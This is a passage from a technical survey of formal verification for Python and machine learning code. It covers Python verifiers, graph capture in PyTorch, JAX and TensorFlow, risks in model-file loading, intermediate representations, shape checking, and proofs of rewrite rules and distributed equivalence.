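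*ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) adds a Python front end to an existing bounded model checker. It accepts integers, floats, Booleans, functions, loops and classes, and uses annotations to fill in missing types. It checks for division by zero, overflow, reads outside an array and violated assertions. To do this, it turns all executions up to a chosen depth into one logical formula and uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied, to search for an input that causes an error. For example, if a program computes the factorial of some n from 1 to 5 and asserts that the result is never 120, the solver finds n = 5.

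The tool gave the right verdict on all 85 small test programs. Farias and colleagues call this soundness, but they describe completeness, and 85 programs can't establish either. Stronger evidence is a bug the tool found in the specification of Ethereum, a blockchain whose rules are written in annotated Python. A function for integer square roots added 1 to an unsigned number. At the largest possible value, the sum wrapped round to zero, and the function later divided by it. The Ethereum maintainers confirmed and fixed the error.

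Mopsa, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, needs no depth limit. In 2021, Raphaël Monat, Abdelraouf Ouadjaout and Antoine Miné extended it to analyse Python programs together with their C extensions. One of their examples is a counter that C code stores in 32 bits. Python code adds 2^p − 1 to it and then adds 1, so the result should be 2^p. The result is correct up to p = 30. At p = 31 the counter wraps round to −2^31 without a warning, and for larger p Python raises an error when it converts the number for C. An analysis of the Python code alone would have to rely on assumptions about this behaviour. Mopsa derives it from the C source and reports possible errors in either language and at the boundary between them. The analysis is automatic and takes minutes for libraries of a few thousand lines, but it does not prove that a function computes what its author intended.

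That requires someone to write a contract, which states what must hold before a call and what will hold after it. Nagini, which Marco Eilers and Peter Müller presented in 2018, checks contracts for a statically typed subset of Python. It handles shared objects with permissions. A function may change an object only if its contract gives it permission, and no other code can hold that permission at the same time. Nagini translates the program and its contracts into Viper, a language built for reasoning about permissions, and an SMT solver does most of the proof.

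*Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) applies contracts to statistics. The tool accepts programs that mypy, a common type checker for Python, can analyse. In the main example, a researcher uses Fisher's method to combine the p-values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three studies, which gives about 0.115. The calculation runs, but verification fails because the contract for Fisher's method requires that the studies were not selected for publication based on their results, and the researcher has not stated this in the program. The tool only requires the researcher to state this condition and can't check whether the studies meet it.

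*VeriPy* (Lwin, 2026) verifies functions from existing projects. Contracts and proof hints go into comments, so the executable code stays the same, and the tool translates the code and comments into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, or into Lean. It accepts only sequential code on exact built-in types, which excludes, for example, a subclass of `int` with its own `__add__`. Within these limits, the proofs can be strong. The web framework Django once replaced its algorithm for writing numbers in base 36, and Lwin proved that both versions return the same string for every non-negative integer and raise the same kind of error for every negative one.

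Lwin also used VeriPy to verify about 94 lines of Python in PyTorch. Large models store a tensor in pieces on several devices, and these lines check from the position and size of each piece that no two pieces overlap. The proof assumes that every piece has a positive size, and it covers only a few lists of integers, not the tensor's contents. When Lwin first tried to prove old and new versions of a function equivalent in ten projects, VeriPy succeeded for four, but in two of those the function had not changed. It rejected the functions from PyTorch and from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models. Later versions of VeriPy accepted the functions from PyTorch and SGLang, but the old and new code was again identical.

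An audit of VeriPy found a flaw that no proof assistant could have caught by itself. Users can add a file of auxiliary Lean lemmas, and this file could introduce the assumption "false". Since everything follows from a false assumption, Lean correctly accepted the theorem "if false, then the function meets its contract", but VeriPy reported only that the function meets its contract. Lwin has fixed this, but no one has yet proved that the whole translation is faithful to Python.

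Gupta and colleagues' PastaLean, the newest of these tools, supports much more of the language. It translates each function into Lean twice, once with exact numbers and simple lists for proofs, and once with floating-point numbers for speed. In each of three collections of programming exercises, Lean accepted the translations of more than 92% of the programs, and at least 97% of the test cases gave the same answer as CPython. PastaLean translates by fixed rules. Some other tools use a language model, which Gupta and colleagues consider unsafe because the model may silently fix a bug while translating.

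They also argue that an error in their own translator is highly unlikely to turn a wrong program into a right one. A common Python mistake suggests otherwise:

```python
def original_length(a):
    b = a
    b.append(0)
    return len(a)
```

Suppose the author meant `b` to be a copy of `a`. In Python, `b = a` only creates a second name for the same list, so for a list of three entries the function returns 4. PastaLean's default rules treat a change to `b` as producing an updated copy and leave `a` unchanged, so the translated function returns 3 and would satisfy a contract that the Python function violates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the default is wrong when two names share an object, and offer a slower mode that models memory. Another limitation matters more for PyTorch, because every PyTorch model is a subclass that overrides a method of its parent. If a variable has the type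 of a parent class but holds an object of a subclass, the translation calls the parent's method, whereas Python would call the subclass's.

### What happens at a call to NumPy or PyTorch

Machine learning code calls a library on almost every line, so a verifier is only as useful here as its treatment of those calls.

| Tool | What it does with a call into a compiled library |
|---|---|
| Static Python | Lets the call run, then checks the class of a result that enters typed code, but not its contents |
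| ESBMC-Python | Had no models of AI libraries in 2024; Farias and colleagues left them to future work |
| Mopsa | Analyses the library's C source, which is practical for a few thousand lines |
| Nagini | Relies on a contract that someone writes for the library function |
| Why3-py | Assumes ready-made contracts for statistical functions, such as those in SciPy |
| VeriPy | Rejects the call unless someone has supplied an explicit model of the function |
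| PastaLean | Substitutes a Lean function, which exists for some of NumPy and pandas |

Only Mopsa examines the code that will actually run, and NumPy and PyTorch are far larger than anything it has handled. With the other tools, a proof about the small model would rely on an unproved assumption such as "`torch.relu` returns the larger of each entry and zero". The proof could show that the loss is never negative if the library behaves as described, but it could not rule out faulty operators like those in PyTorch's compiler. This may still be a reasonable way to divide the work if a separate proof about the tensor program and its compiler can later establish the assumptions. That requires extracting the tensor program from the surrounding Python, as `torch.compile` does.

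### From 2020 to 2026

In 2020, a British and Japanese project on self-driving cars reported that formally based static analysis was not available for Python. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advised companies to consider rewriting safety-critical software in a verifiable language. In *Verification of the learned model*, project members Khlaaf and Ryan called such analysis techniques for Python "almost non-existent" and gave three reasons: safety engineers discourage dynamically typed languages, so Python had little presence in critical systems; researchers therefore had little incentive to build tools for it; and it is hard to predict which code a Python program will run and where its data will go.

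The judgement was somewhat too harsh even then, since Nagini had existed for two years. Khlaaf and Ryan supported it partly by claiming that the language itself prevents overflow, but this is true only of Python's built-in integers. The Ethereum bug was an overflow in a Python program that used fixed-size numbers, and tensors use them too.

By 2026 the second reason largely no longer applies. AI systems write and run a great deal of Python, and Gupta and colleagues built PastaLean mainly to check such code. Python is still hard to analyse, so the new tools restrict the programs they accept. A team can now prove that a short function on numbers, strings and lists meets an exact contract, if someone writes the contract and usually some hints. No published tool can take an ordinary PyTorch training script and prove that it computes the intended function. For such software, the advice to move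 the critical part into a more restricted language still applies.

### Model files that can run code

Loading a trained model can break guarantees that have been correctly proved about the program that loads it. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can make Python look up a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. This is reflection again, but whoever made the file chooses the names. A malicious model file can therefore delete data or steal passwords as soon as it is loaded. It can also replace methods in the running program, including verified ones.

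PyTorch's answer is a restricted loader. Users select it with the `weights_only` option, which became the default in version 2.6 in January 2025. The loader accepts only some pickle instructions and allows calls only to listed functions and classes, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors. In effect, it defines a subset of pickle that is supposed to be safe.

In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially crafted file run an attacker's code even when `torch.load` was restricted with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6 fixed it. People had used this option specifically for files they did not trust, so it was more dangerous than a loader everyone knew to be unsafe.

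The restriction relied on checks that seemed to exclude dangerous files, but nobody had proved that they did. A suitable specification would say that, for every possible file, the loader must either reject it or run only the listed functions, and that those functions must do nothing except build the permitted objects. A proof would have to cover every route by which the loader accepts a file, as well as the compiled code behind the listed functions. Testing the loader against known malicious files cannot replace a proof, because an attacker can make a new file.

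Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids most of the problem by storing no instructions. A file begins with the length of its header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the numbers follow as plain bytes. For the small model with 32-bit numbers, the header would list W with shape 2 × 2 at bytes 0 to 15, and b with two entries at bytes 16 to 23. A loader can check that each tensor lies inside the file, that its length matches its shape, and that no two tensors overlap. These are simple conditions on integers that the verifiers described above can handle easily.

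The format does not protect against a bug in the program that reads it, and it covers only the weights. Some models come with their own Python files, which users have to run and therefore trust. The checks also do not test whether the numbers are correct. If someone saves the small model's W with its rows and columns swapped, the file still describes a 2 × 2 matrix in bytes 0 to 15, and the loader accepts it.

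## How do frameworks turn Python into an analysable tensor program?

Machine learning frameworks avoid most of the difficulties of analysing Python by extracting a smaller program from the code. They usually do this by tracing, which means running a function once and recording only its tensor operations. For example, tracing a Python loop over three layers records each layer's operations in sequence, with no loop, list or class.

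The danger is that one run follows only one path. Take a function that returns x if its entries have a positive sum, and −x otherwise:

```python
def f(x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return x
    return -x
```

For x = [1, 2], the sum is 3, so `f` returns x. The sum and the comparison don't contribute any numbers to the result, so a naive trace amounts to "return x". On [−1, −2], this trace returns [−1, −2], whereas `f` returns [1, 2].

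To say exactly what went wrong, let P be the Python function, s everything it reads besides its argument (global variables, attributes and so on), G the recorded graph, and g a check that runs before the graph. The capture is correct if

$$\forall x, s:\quad g(x,s)\ \Rightarrow\ G(x)=P(x,s).$$

If P also changes lists or attributes, the captured program has to make the same changes. The naive trace has no check, so g is always true, and x = [−1, −2] is a counterexample. A framework can repair this by putting both branches into G, by making g stricter, or by refusing to capture the function. The main tools differ in which of these they do when they receive `f` and the example [1, 2]:

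| Tool | What it does with `f` | Result for [−1, −2] |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.jit.trace` | Records one path and prints a warning | [−1, −2], which is wrong |
| `torch.jit.script` | Compiles both branches from the source code | [1, 2] |
| `tf.function` | Rewrites the `if` as a conditional in the graph | [1, 2] |
| `jax.jit` | Raises an error | [1, 2] after a rewrite |
| `torch.compile` | Splits the program at the `if` | [1, 2] |
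| `torch.compile` with `fullgraph=True` | Raises an error | [1, 2] after a rewrite |
| `torch.export` | Raises an error | [1, 2] after a rewrite |

### TensorFlow graphs and TorchScript

When Google released TensorFlow in 2015, users wrote Python that built a graph, then ran it with a separate command. An `if` on a tensor raised an error because the tensor had no value yet, so programmers had to call `tf.cond`, which adds a conditional to the graph. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs operations immediately and extracts a graph only from functions marked with `tf.function`. Its AutoGraph component rewrites the source code of these functions to turn an `if` on a tensor into `tf.cond`, so `f` works unchanged. Other Python code in the function, such as a `print` or a list append, runs only during tracing.

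PyTorch's older system, TorchScript, offered two methods. `torch.jit.trace` is the naive trace described above. It checks the result, but by default it reruns the trace on the same example input, so the wrong trace of `f` passes. `torch.jit.script` reads the source code instead and keeps both branches. It accepts what PyTorch describes as a "statically typed subset of Python". Users could also combine the methods, and the documentation gives an example in which scripted code calls a traced image classifier. A combined program could therefore keep every branch in its scripted code but only the path taken by the example input in its traced code.

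TorchScript came closer than any other front end here to a verifiable subset of Python, because it had a written language reference and its compiler rejected code outside the subset. But PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10 and now recommends `torch.export` instead, or a newer runtime called ExecuTorch for small devices. PyTorch also no longer guarantees that TorchScript works on Python 3.14, according to the release notes for that version of PyTorch.

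According to PyTorch, `torch.export`, the replacement for TorchScript, supports more Python features because bytecode is easier to cover comprehensively, but unlike TorchScript it does not capture Python's control flow or data structures. This allows more models to be exported, but makes it harder to state which Python programs `torch.export` captures correctly, and verification requires such a statement.

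### JAX and the purity requirement

JAX, Google's newer framework, calls the function with placeholders called tracers, which have a shape and a number type but contain no numbers. Each operation on a tracer adds a line to a program in JAX's intermediate representation, called a jaxpr. When Python reaches the `if` in `f`, it needs to know whether the condition is true. The tracer has no value to test, so JAX raises an error. The author has to write the conditional explicitly:

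```python
def f(x):
    return jax.lax.cond(x.sum() > 0, lambda x: x, lambda x: -x, x)
```

JAX traces both small functions and produces this jaxpr, slightly simplified:

```
{ lambda ; a:f32[2]. let
    b:f32[] = reduce_sum[axes=(0,)] a
    c:bool[] = gt b 0.0
    d:i32[] = convert_element_type[new_dtype=int32] c
    e:f32[2] = cond[branches=(
        { lambda ; a:f32[2]. let b:f32[2] = neg a in (b,) }
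        { lambda ; a:f32[2]. let in (a,) }
      )] d a
  in (e,) }
```

Each variable receives one value of a fixed shape and type. The comparison produces 0 or 1, which selects either the negated input or the unchanged input. An analysis of this program never has to determine what `+` refers to or which class an object has.

JAX reuses the compiled program for later inputs with the same shapes and number types. Its check g covers little of the surrounding state s, so JAX requires functions to be pure, meaning that their results depend only on their arguments and they change nothing else. JAX does not fully enforce this. Suppose a function returns `scale * x`, where `scale` is a global variable equal to 1. The first compiled call on [1, 2] returns [1, 2]. If the program then sets `scale` to 2 and calls the compiled function on [1, 2] again, it still returns [1, 2], whereas ordinary Python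 would return [2, 4]. Tracing has stored the old value as a constant, so a proof about the jaxpr cannot reveal the mistake. JAX therefore accepts this impure function even though it rejects `f`, which is pure.

The purity requirement also determines how JAX programs handle state and randomness. Arrays do not change in place, so `x.at[0].set(5)` returns a new array. A training step receives the old weights and returns new ones. A function that needs random numbers receives a key as an argument, and the same key gives the same numbers. These constraints are inconvenient for programmers used to PyTorch, but they remove many of the aliasing problems that make Python hard to verify.

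### TorchDynamo's guards and graph breaks

`torch.compile` is supposed to work on existing PyTorch code, so it cannot require purity. Instead, TorchDynamo has to deal with the surrounding state directly. Yuan and colleagues divide its work into four tasks:

1. Symbolic execution. TorchDynamo goes through the function's bytecode one instruction at a time, with symbolic stand-ins for the real values. Each PyTorch operation adds a node to the graph.
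2. Guards. It records the assumptions it has made, for example that x has two 32-bit entries or that a setting is a Python float. Before it reuses the graph, it checks these assumptions again, and it recompiles if one fails.
3. Graph breaks. When it reaches code it can't handle, it compiles the graph so far, lets the Python interpreter run the difficult part, and can start a new graph afterwards.
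4. Side effects. It notes changes to lists, attributes and global variables, and generates bytecode that carries out the necessary changes when the compiled code runs.

For `f`, the first graph computes the sum and compares it with zero, and the Python interpreter uses the result to select a branch. With [1, 2], nothing remains to compute. When [−1, −2] follows, the guards succeed because the shape and type are the same, but the interpreter takes the other branch, and TorchDynamo compiles a small graph for the negation. The result is correct. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (2025) demonstrates the same mechanism on a function with a data-dependent branch, for which `torch.compile` reports two graphs and one graph break.

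If the condition were `x.shape[0] > 2`, TorchDynamo could check it before running any tensor operation, so it would keep only the branch it needs and add a guard on the size. It doesn't do this with the sum, because it would have to compute part of the graph to find out whether it may use the graph.

Graph breaks let the program run correctly but make proofs about it harder. In exact arithmetic, the sum of the entries in `f`'s result is never negative. This is easy to prove from a single graph that contains the condition and both branches. After the split, one graph returns true or false and another negates a vector. Neither has this property on its own, so the proof would have to include the Python code between them. Setting `fullgraph=True` turns every graph break into an error, which makes it a good first step in verifying a compiled model.

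TorchDynamo also depends on details of the interpreter that change with new Python versions. According to the release announcement (PyTorch, 2026), PyTorch 2.14 supports ordinary execution on Python 3.15, but `torch.compile` raises an error there because TorchDynamo can't yet handle that version. A proof that TorchDynamo reads bytecode correctly would also need revising when these details change.

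### The whole graph in torch.export

`torch.export` produces a program that can run outside Python, so it cannot leave difficult code to the Python interpreter. PyTorch's tutorial shows the export failing on a model almost identical to `f`, which returns the sine of x if the sum is positive and the cosine otherwise. A similar PyTorch example produces the error "could not guard on data-dependent expression Eq(u0, 1)", where u0 stands for the outcome of the test, which `torch.export` can't determine during tracing.

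As in JAX, the author has to write the conditional explicitly:

```python
def f(x):
    return torch.cond(x.sum() > 0, lambda x: x.clone(), lambda x: -x, (x,))
```

The exported graph then contains the sum, the comparison and a conditional with two subgraphs, as in PyTorch's example of a similar model. Both branches must take the same arguments and return tensors of matching shape and type. The first branch copies x because a branch cannot return its own input under a second name. The copy slightly changes the program's meaning, because a caller who changes the result for [1, 2] also changes x in the original `f` but not in the new version.

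PyTorch 2.14 adds `torch.switch` for choosing among more than two branches, which previously required nested conditionals. It is useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks. PyTorch labels the interface as unstable.

In the formula above, g now consists mainly of conditions on shapes. According to PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025), torch.export records every assumption that the program and PyTorch's own routines make about input shapes, and stops with an error if it cannot confirm one. For example, if the captured code is valid only for inputs with at most five rows, the error message includes a suggestion to declare five as the maximum. By default, the exported program also checks its inputs against these conditions when it runs. PyTorch 2.14 introduces an experimental way to declare variable dimensions next to the function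 itself. The compiler then cannot silently specialise the program to the input size used during capture, and a branch that depends on such a dimension raises an error.

The PyTorch 2.6 documentation describes the exported graph as a guaranteed "sound representation of the original program". According to the current reference, however, the guarantee covers tensor shapes but not values, and the default, non-strict mode leaves some implicit assumptions unchecked. In this mode, the ordinary Python interpreter runs the code with fake tensors, which have shapes but no data, and the tool records only the operations performed on them.

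In one of PyTorch's own examples, a model returns `x + id(x)`, where `id` is a built-in Python function that returns a number identifying an object, in CPython its memory address. Non-strict export succeeds, but it stores the `id` of the placeholder used for tracing as a constant in the graph, although in Python the number can differ for every tensor. A setting or a counter read from ordinary Python can end up in the graph in the same way. Strict mode, which uses TorchDynamo, checks more of the assumptions made during tracing but rejects more programs. That tradeoff is probably worth it for a team that plans to prove something about an exported graph. For debugging, `draft_export` is meant to produce a graph even when there are possible soundness problems, along with a report that lists them.

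### Four target languages as verifiable subsets

Once the capture has succeeded, an analyser only has to handle the graph's language. The four main candidates for a verifiable subset are the jaxpr; Core ATen, which is PyTorch's core operator set; StableHLO, a common input language for compilers such as XLA; and ONNX, the exchange format that most neural network verifiers read.

| Language | Control flow | State and mutation | Randomness | Compatibility |
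|---|---|---|---|---|
| jaxpr | `cond`, `while`, `scan` | Ordinary arrays never change; state enters and leaves as values | Key passed as an input | No promise for saved programs |
| Core ATen | `cond`, `while_loop` | No mutation after conversion; updated state becomes an extra output | Operators that use a hidden generator | Saved files may not load in newer versions |
| StableHLO | `if`, `case`, `while` | Tensors never change; a few operations exchange data with the outside | Generator state passed in and returned, plus an older operator without it | Five years backward, two years forward |
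| ONNX | `If`, `Loop`, `Scan` | Tensors never change | Operators with an optional seed | Numbered versions of each operator |

None of the four has an official formal semantics. The jaxpr has a formal grammar and a type for every variable, but JAX's documentation and code define what each operation does. The tools in the next section therefore have to supply their own definitions before they can prove anything about a captured graph.

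Core ATen is attractive mainly because it is small. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, including variants, and a conversion step called `run_decompositions` reduces them to roughly 200. According to PyTorch, this step can also replace in-place operations with ones that return a new tensor. If a model updates a running average, the graph returns the new average as an additional output, and the code around the graph stores it. But the graph may still not be a mathematical function of its inputs, because it can call random operators such as dropout, which read and advance a generator that isn't among those inputs. The graph can also contain custom operators, and an analyser has only their names and types unless someone supplies a definition. `torch.export.load` uses pickle, so PyTorch advises against loading saved graphs from untrusted sources. New releases may also be unable to read old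 files.

StableHLO has the most careful specification. For each operation, it gives the inputs and outputs, numbered constraints on them, and the result, partly in formulas. It also has a reference interpreter. In *Evaluating Cross-Architecture Performance Modeling of Distributed ML Workloads Using StableHLO*, Svedas, Laubeuf and colleagues (2026) chose it as a common input for several hardware simulators. They rate StableHLO and ONNX as stable, but not PyTorch's FX graphs or HLO, the internal language of XLA. They also found that StableHLO could express a full training step and the communication between chips, whereas ONNX is designed mainly for running trained models and lacks communication operations.

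Even this specification deliberately leaves some results open by letting an implementation choose how to group the terms of a sum. Suppose x = [1, 10⁸, −10⁸] in 32-bit floating point. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 1 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸. Adding the last two entries first gives 1. The explicit version of `f` returns −x with one grouping and x with the other, and both implementations follow the specification. A proof based on StableHLO must either hold for every permitted grouping or assume a particular one. The compatibility promise also excludes numerical accuracy, so a program that loads correctly after four years may still return slightly different numbers.

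StableHLO is built with MLIR, a toolkit for defining intermediate representations. MLIR automatically checks that a program is well formed, for example that an operation's inputs have the right types. It does not check that translating the program to a lower-level language preserves its meaning. Absar (2026) explains in *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* that the evidence that meaning is preserved lies in C++ code and tests, and that the intermediate representation has no place to store a proof.

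ONNX numbers the versions of its operator set. Each file states which version it uses, and a change in an operator's behaviour requires a new number. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, shows why this is necessary. Given a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros, softmax up to version 12 by default treats all four entries as one group and returns 0.25 for each. From version 13, it uses only the last dimension by default, so each group has two entries and each result is 0.5. A verifier that ignores the version number can therefore prove a property of a different function from the one the file specifies. The operator descriptions are mostly prose, with a reference implementation in Python. A working group is writing a stricter profile for safety-related uses.

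Branches also cause difficulty when exporting a PyTorch model to ONNX. *torch.onnx.export and a model with a test* shows a model that doubles x or negates it depending on the sum of x, and the export fails until the programmer rewrites the branch with `torch.cond`.

Explicit loops can still make a captured program hard to analyse. A `while` in a jaxpr or in StableHLO may run forever, so an analysis needs a bound or an argument that the loop ends. PyTorch's release notes for 2.14 list a fixed maximum number of iterations among the constraints on `torch.while_loop`, which makes termination easy to show. For a new verifier, StableHLO without unbounded loops looks like the best starting point because it has a written specification and a long compatibility promise. ONNX remains the practical choice for checking a trained network with existing solvers.

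### What capture leaves unverified

A theorem about a captured graph applies to the original Python function only if the tool captured that function correctly. Proving the tool correct would mean proving the formula above for every Python function it accepts, and the missing definition of Python prevents this. Translation validation, which checks each capture separately, still requires a definition of at least the Python features in that function. Developers therefore rely on differential testing, which misses errors in any branch the test inputs don't reach. Of the 116 silent compiler errors that Li and colleagues collected, 18 came from capturing the wrong computation and another five from reusing a graph when it no longer applied.

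With `torch.compile`, the trusted computing base also includes the code that, on every call, evaluates the guards, selects the right graph and carries out the recorded side effects. An exported program needs much less such code, but it still needs some to load the weights and store any updated state.

The framework and the way the programmer divides the code determine how much of training is inside the graph. In JAX, one jaxpr can contain a whole training step, including the loss, the gradient and the weight update. PyTorch's AOTAutograd component derives the gradient graph from the captured forward graph, so an error in the capture also affects the gradient. The optimizer often runs as separate code. In both frameworks, ordinary Python usually reads the data, calls the training step in a loop, changes the learning rate and saves the results.

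Mistakes in that code can make a correct graph useless. Suppose a data loader shuffles the inputs x of the small model from the first section but does not apply the same shuffle to the targets t. Each call then computes the correct loss and gradient for mismatched inputs and targets. A proof about the training step would still hold, because the step accepts any x and t of the right shape.

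## What can be proved about a tensor program?

Once a framework has captured a graph and a verification tool has defined the graph's operations, the easiest property to prove is that the tensor shapes fit together. It is more valuable to prove that two graphs compute the same function, because compilers and training systems constantly replace one graph with another.

### Shapes

Every tensor operation has a rule for shapes. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix gives an m × n matrix, and the operation fails if the inner sizes differ. When all input sizes are known, a tool can check a graph by applying these rules in order. Checking is harder if the tool must analyze the Python code before capture or cover inputs of many sizes.

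Shape errors usually cause a crash, but the crash can come late. Suppose a program reads 1,000 training examples in batches of 64. The first 15 batches are full and the last has 40 examples, so code that assumes 64 rows fails only at the end of the first pass through the data.

Pythia, which Sifis Lagouvardos and colleagues presented in 2020, looks for such errors in TensorFlow programs without running them. It follows the possible shapes of each tensor through the library calls. It found 11 of the 14 shape bugs in an independent collection of real TensorFlow errors, and about 85% of its warnings were correct. It missed the other three, so a program without warnings may still contain a shape error.

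PyTea, from Ho Young Jhoo and colleagues (2021), does the same for PyTorch. It follows every path through the code, collects the constraints that each path's operations place on shapes, and passes them to an SMT solver. It detected errors in code from PyTorch's official repository and from Stack Overflow within seconds. It is this fast only when training code has simple loops and few branches, because each new branch can double the number of paths.

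Gradual checkers let programmers leave some sizes unknown. Momoko Hattori, Naoki Kobayashi and Ryosuke Sato built one in 2023 for neural networks written in OCaml. It infers the shapes it can and inserts a run-time check wherever it can't prove that the shapes fit. Programmers can add annotations to make the inference more precise. Zeina Migeed and colleagues developed gradual shapes for PyTorch in 2024 and used them to remove branches. TorchDynamo needs a guard for a test such as `x.shape[0] > 2`, but if the programmer has declared that the first dimension is at least 3, such a tool can remove the test for all inputs that fit the declaration.

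Static checkers cannot determine every tensor size. The expression `x[x > 0]` keeps only positive entries, so [1, −2, 3] gives two entries and [1, 2, 3] gives three. Without the values, a checker can establish only that the result has at most three entries. In other cases the arithmetic is too hard. Reshaping an m × n matrix into a p × q matrix requires mn = pq, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The checker must then either risk a false alarm or leave the check until the program runs.

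A program with consistent shapes can still be wrong. In the earlier example where b was a column instead of a plain vector, PyTorch's broadcasting rules permitted every step, so a tool that checks only for crashes would accept the program. A tool could reject it if the programmer had declared that the result has two entries, and frameworks written in Lean can make such a declaration part of the tensor's type. But a shape check can't catch a sign error, because a tensor and its negative have the same shape.

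### Rewrites that hold for every tensor

A compiler speeds up a graph with rewrite rules, which replace a group of operations with a faster group that should give the same result. Many rules are correct only under certain conditions. For example, adding a zeros to the front of a vector and then b more is the same as adding a + b zeros at once. But the padding operation also accepts negative numbers, which remove entries. Padding [5, 6] by −1 gives [6], and padding that by 1 gives [0, 6], whereas padding [5, 6] by −1 + 1 = 0 leaves it unchanged. Requiring a and b to be non-negative rules out such cases.

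Compilers apply such rules to tensors of any size and any rank (number of dimensions). *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tool that automatically proves rules for every size and rank. It uses an invented rule to show why checking one rank is not enough. The rule's left-hand program keeps the first half of each dimension, and its right-hand program keeps every second entry along each dimension. Both then write a zero wherever all indices are at least 1, counting from 0.

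For the vector [1, 2, 3, 4], the left program keeps [1, 2] and the right one keeps [1, 3]. Both then replace the last entry with zero and return [1, 0]. The rule holds for this and every other vector. It fails for the 4 × 4 matrix that contains the numbers 1 to 16, row by row, because the left program returns the rows (1, 2) and (5, 0), while the right one returns (1, 3) and (9, 0).

A rule might therefore hold for ranks 1 to 6 and fail at rank 7, and nobody can check every rank separately. In this example, though, checking rank 2 is enough to cover all higher ranks. Wherever the two results differ, at least one index must be 0, because otherwise both programs would have written a zero there. At least one index must also be 1 or more, because both programs leave the first entry, where every index is 0, unchanged. So we can reduce any higher-rank counterexample to rank 2 by keeping one dimension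 with each kind of index and dropping the rest.

TensorRight automates this argument. It writes both results at an arbitrary position as a formula and counts the distinct conditions and tensor accesses in it. From these counts it computes a bound on the rank. If a counterexample exists at any higher rank, one also exists at the bound. When dimensions play different roles, such as those that a matrix product sums over and those it keeps, each group gets its own bound. An SMT solver then checks all ranks up to the bounds. Sizes need no bound because the solver treats a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values and its sizes as arbitrary whole numbers.

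Arora's team tested the tool on 175 rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier, a part of the compiler that runs during every compilation. The tool's language could express 121 of them, and the tool proved 115, almost all within a second. Two older tools, TASO and PET, check only fixed ranks and sizes. TASO could express 14 of the rules and verified 6, while PET could express 18 and verified 16.

TensorRight can also help developers extend a rule. XLA merges padding into a convolution only in simple cases because, according to a comment in its source code, the developers chose not to think about the harder ones. TensorRight was used to prove a version of the rule that covers them.

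TensorRight cannot express reshape and similar operations, whose results depend on the order in which a tensor's entries are stored. People also have to restate each rule in TensorRight's language, so XLA's C++ code may contain a mistake that the restated rule doesn't. Its proofs treat indices as unbounded integers, so they would not have caught the overflow in the XLA rewrite that numbered 300 positions with 8-bit integers.

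### E-graphs and equality saturation

Given a set of correct rules, a tool can try to prove two whole graphs equal by rewriting one into the other. The difficulty is choosing the order in which to apply the rules. For example, cancelling the 2s in (a × 2) / 2 gives a. But if the tool first rewrites a × 2 as a + a, the expression becomes (a + a) / 2, and the cancellation rule no longer matches.

An e-graph avoids choosing between equal versions of an expression by keeping all of them. It groups expressions that are known to be equal into classes, and each operation takes classes as its inputs. Applying a rule adds the new expression to the class of the old one and deletes nothing, so a × 2 and a + a are both available for later steps. When two classes x and y turn out to be equal, the tool merges them, and also merges f(x) and f(y) for every operation f. Equality saturation means applying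 all rules in this way until they produce nothing new.

If the outputs of two graphs end up in the same class, the graphs are equivalent, provided the rules are correct. If they don't, the graphs may differ, or the tool may lack a rule.

### One multiplication on two devices

Large models need many chips, so a training or serving system has to split operations across them. Multiplying the row [1, 2] by the column [3, 4] gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. To split this over two chips, the system gives the first entries to one and the second entries to the other. The first chip calculates 3 and the second calculates 8. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial results and gives both chips the sum, 11.

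If the all-reduce is missing, one device continues with 3 and the other with 8. Each number has the shape of the correct result, so nothing crashes and a shape checker finds no error.

An equivalence checker replaces the numbers by symbols. The program for one device computes

$$y = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2.$$

In the correct distributed program, the devices compute $r_1 = x_1w_1$ and $r_2 = x_2w_2$, and each ends with $r_1 + r_2$. The checker has an SMT solver search for real numbers that make this sum differ from $y$. None exist, which proves the split correct for all inputs. Without the all-reduce, the first device ends with only $x_1w_1$, which differs from $y$ whenever $x_2w_2$ is not zero. The original numbers are one counterexample, since they give 3 on the first device instead of 11.

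A checker based on e-graphs reaches the same verdicts with a rule instead. Under this rule, a row split into two pieces times a column split to match equals the sum of the two smaller products. Applying the rule to the one-device program adds this sum to the output's equivalence class. The correct distributed program computes the same sum, so its output joins that class. In the faulty program, the first device outputs a single product. No rule connects that product to the sum, so the checker does not accept the program.

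### From two devices to whole language models

Three recent checkers apply these methods to real language models. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) compares the plan for a distributed training step with a plan for one device. Scalify, from *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025), makes a similar comparison for inference (running a trained model). Emerge, from *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026), compares two separately written implementations of the same model.

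| | TrainVerify | Scalify | Emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SMT solver | Equality saturation with hand-written rules | E-graph with automatically generated rules |
| Largest model | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Mistral, 12 billion |
| Time for that model | 9 hours | 2 minutes 37 seconds | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| Known bugs detected | 14 of 14 | 17 of 19 | 10 of 13 |
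| New bugs | 3 kinds | 5 | 8 |

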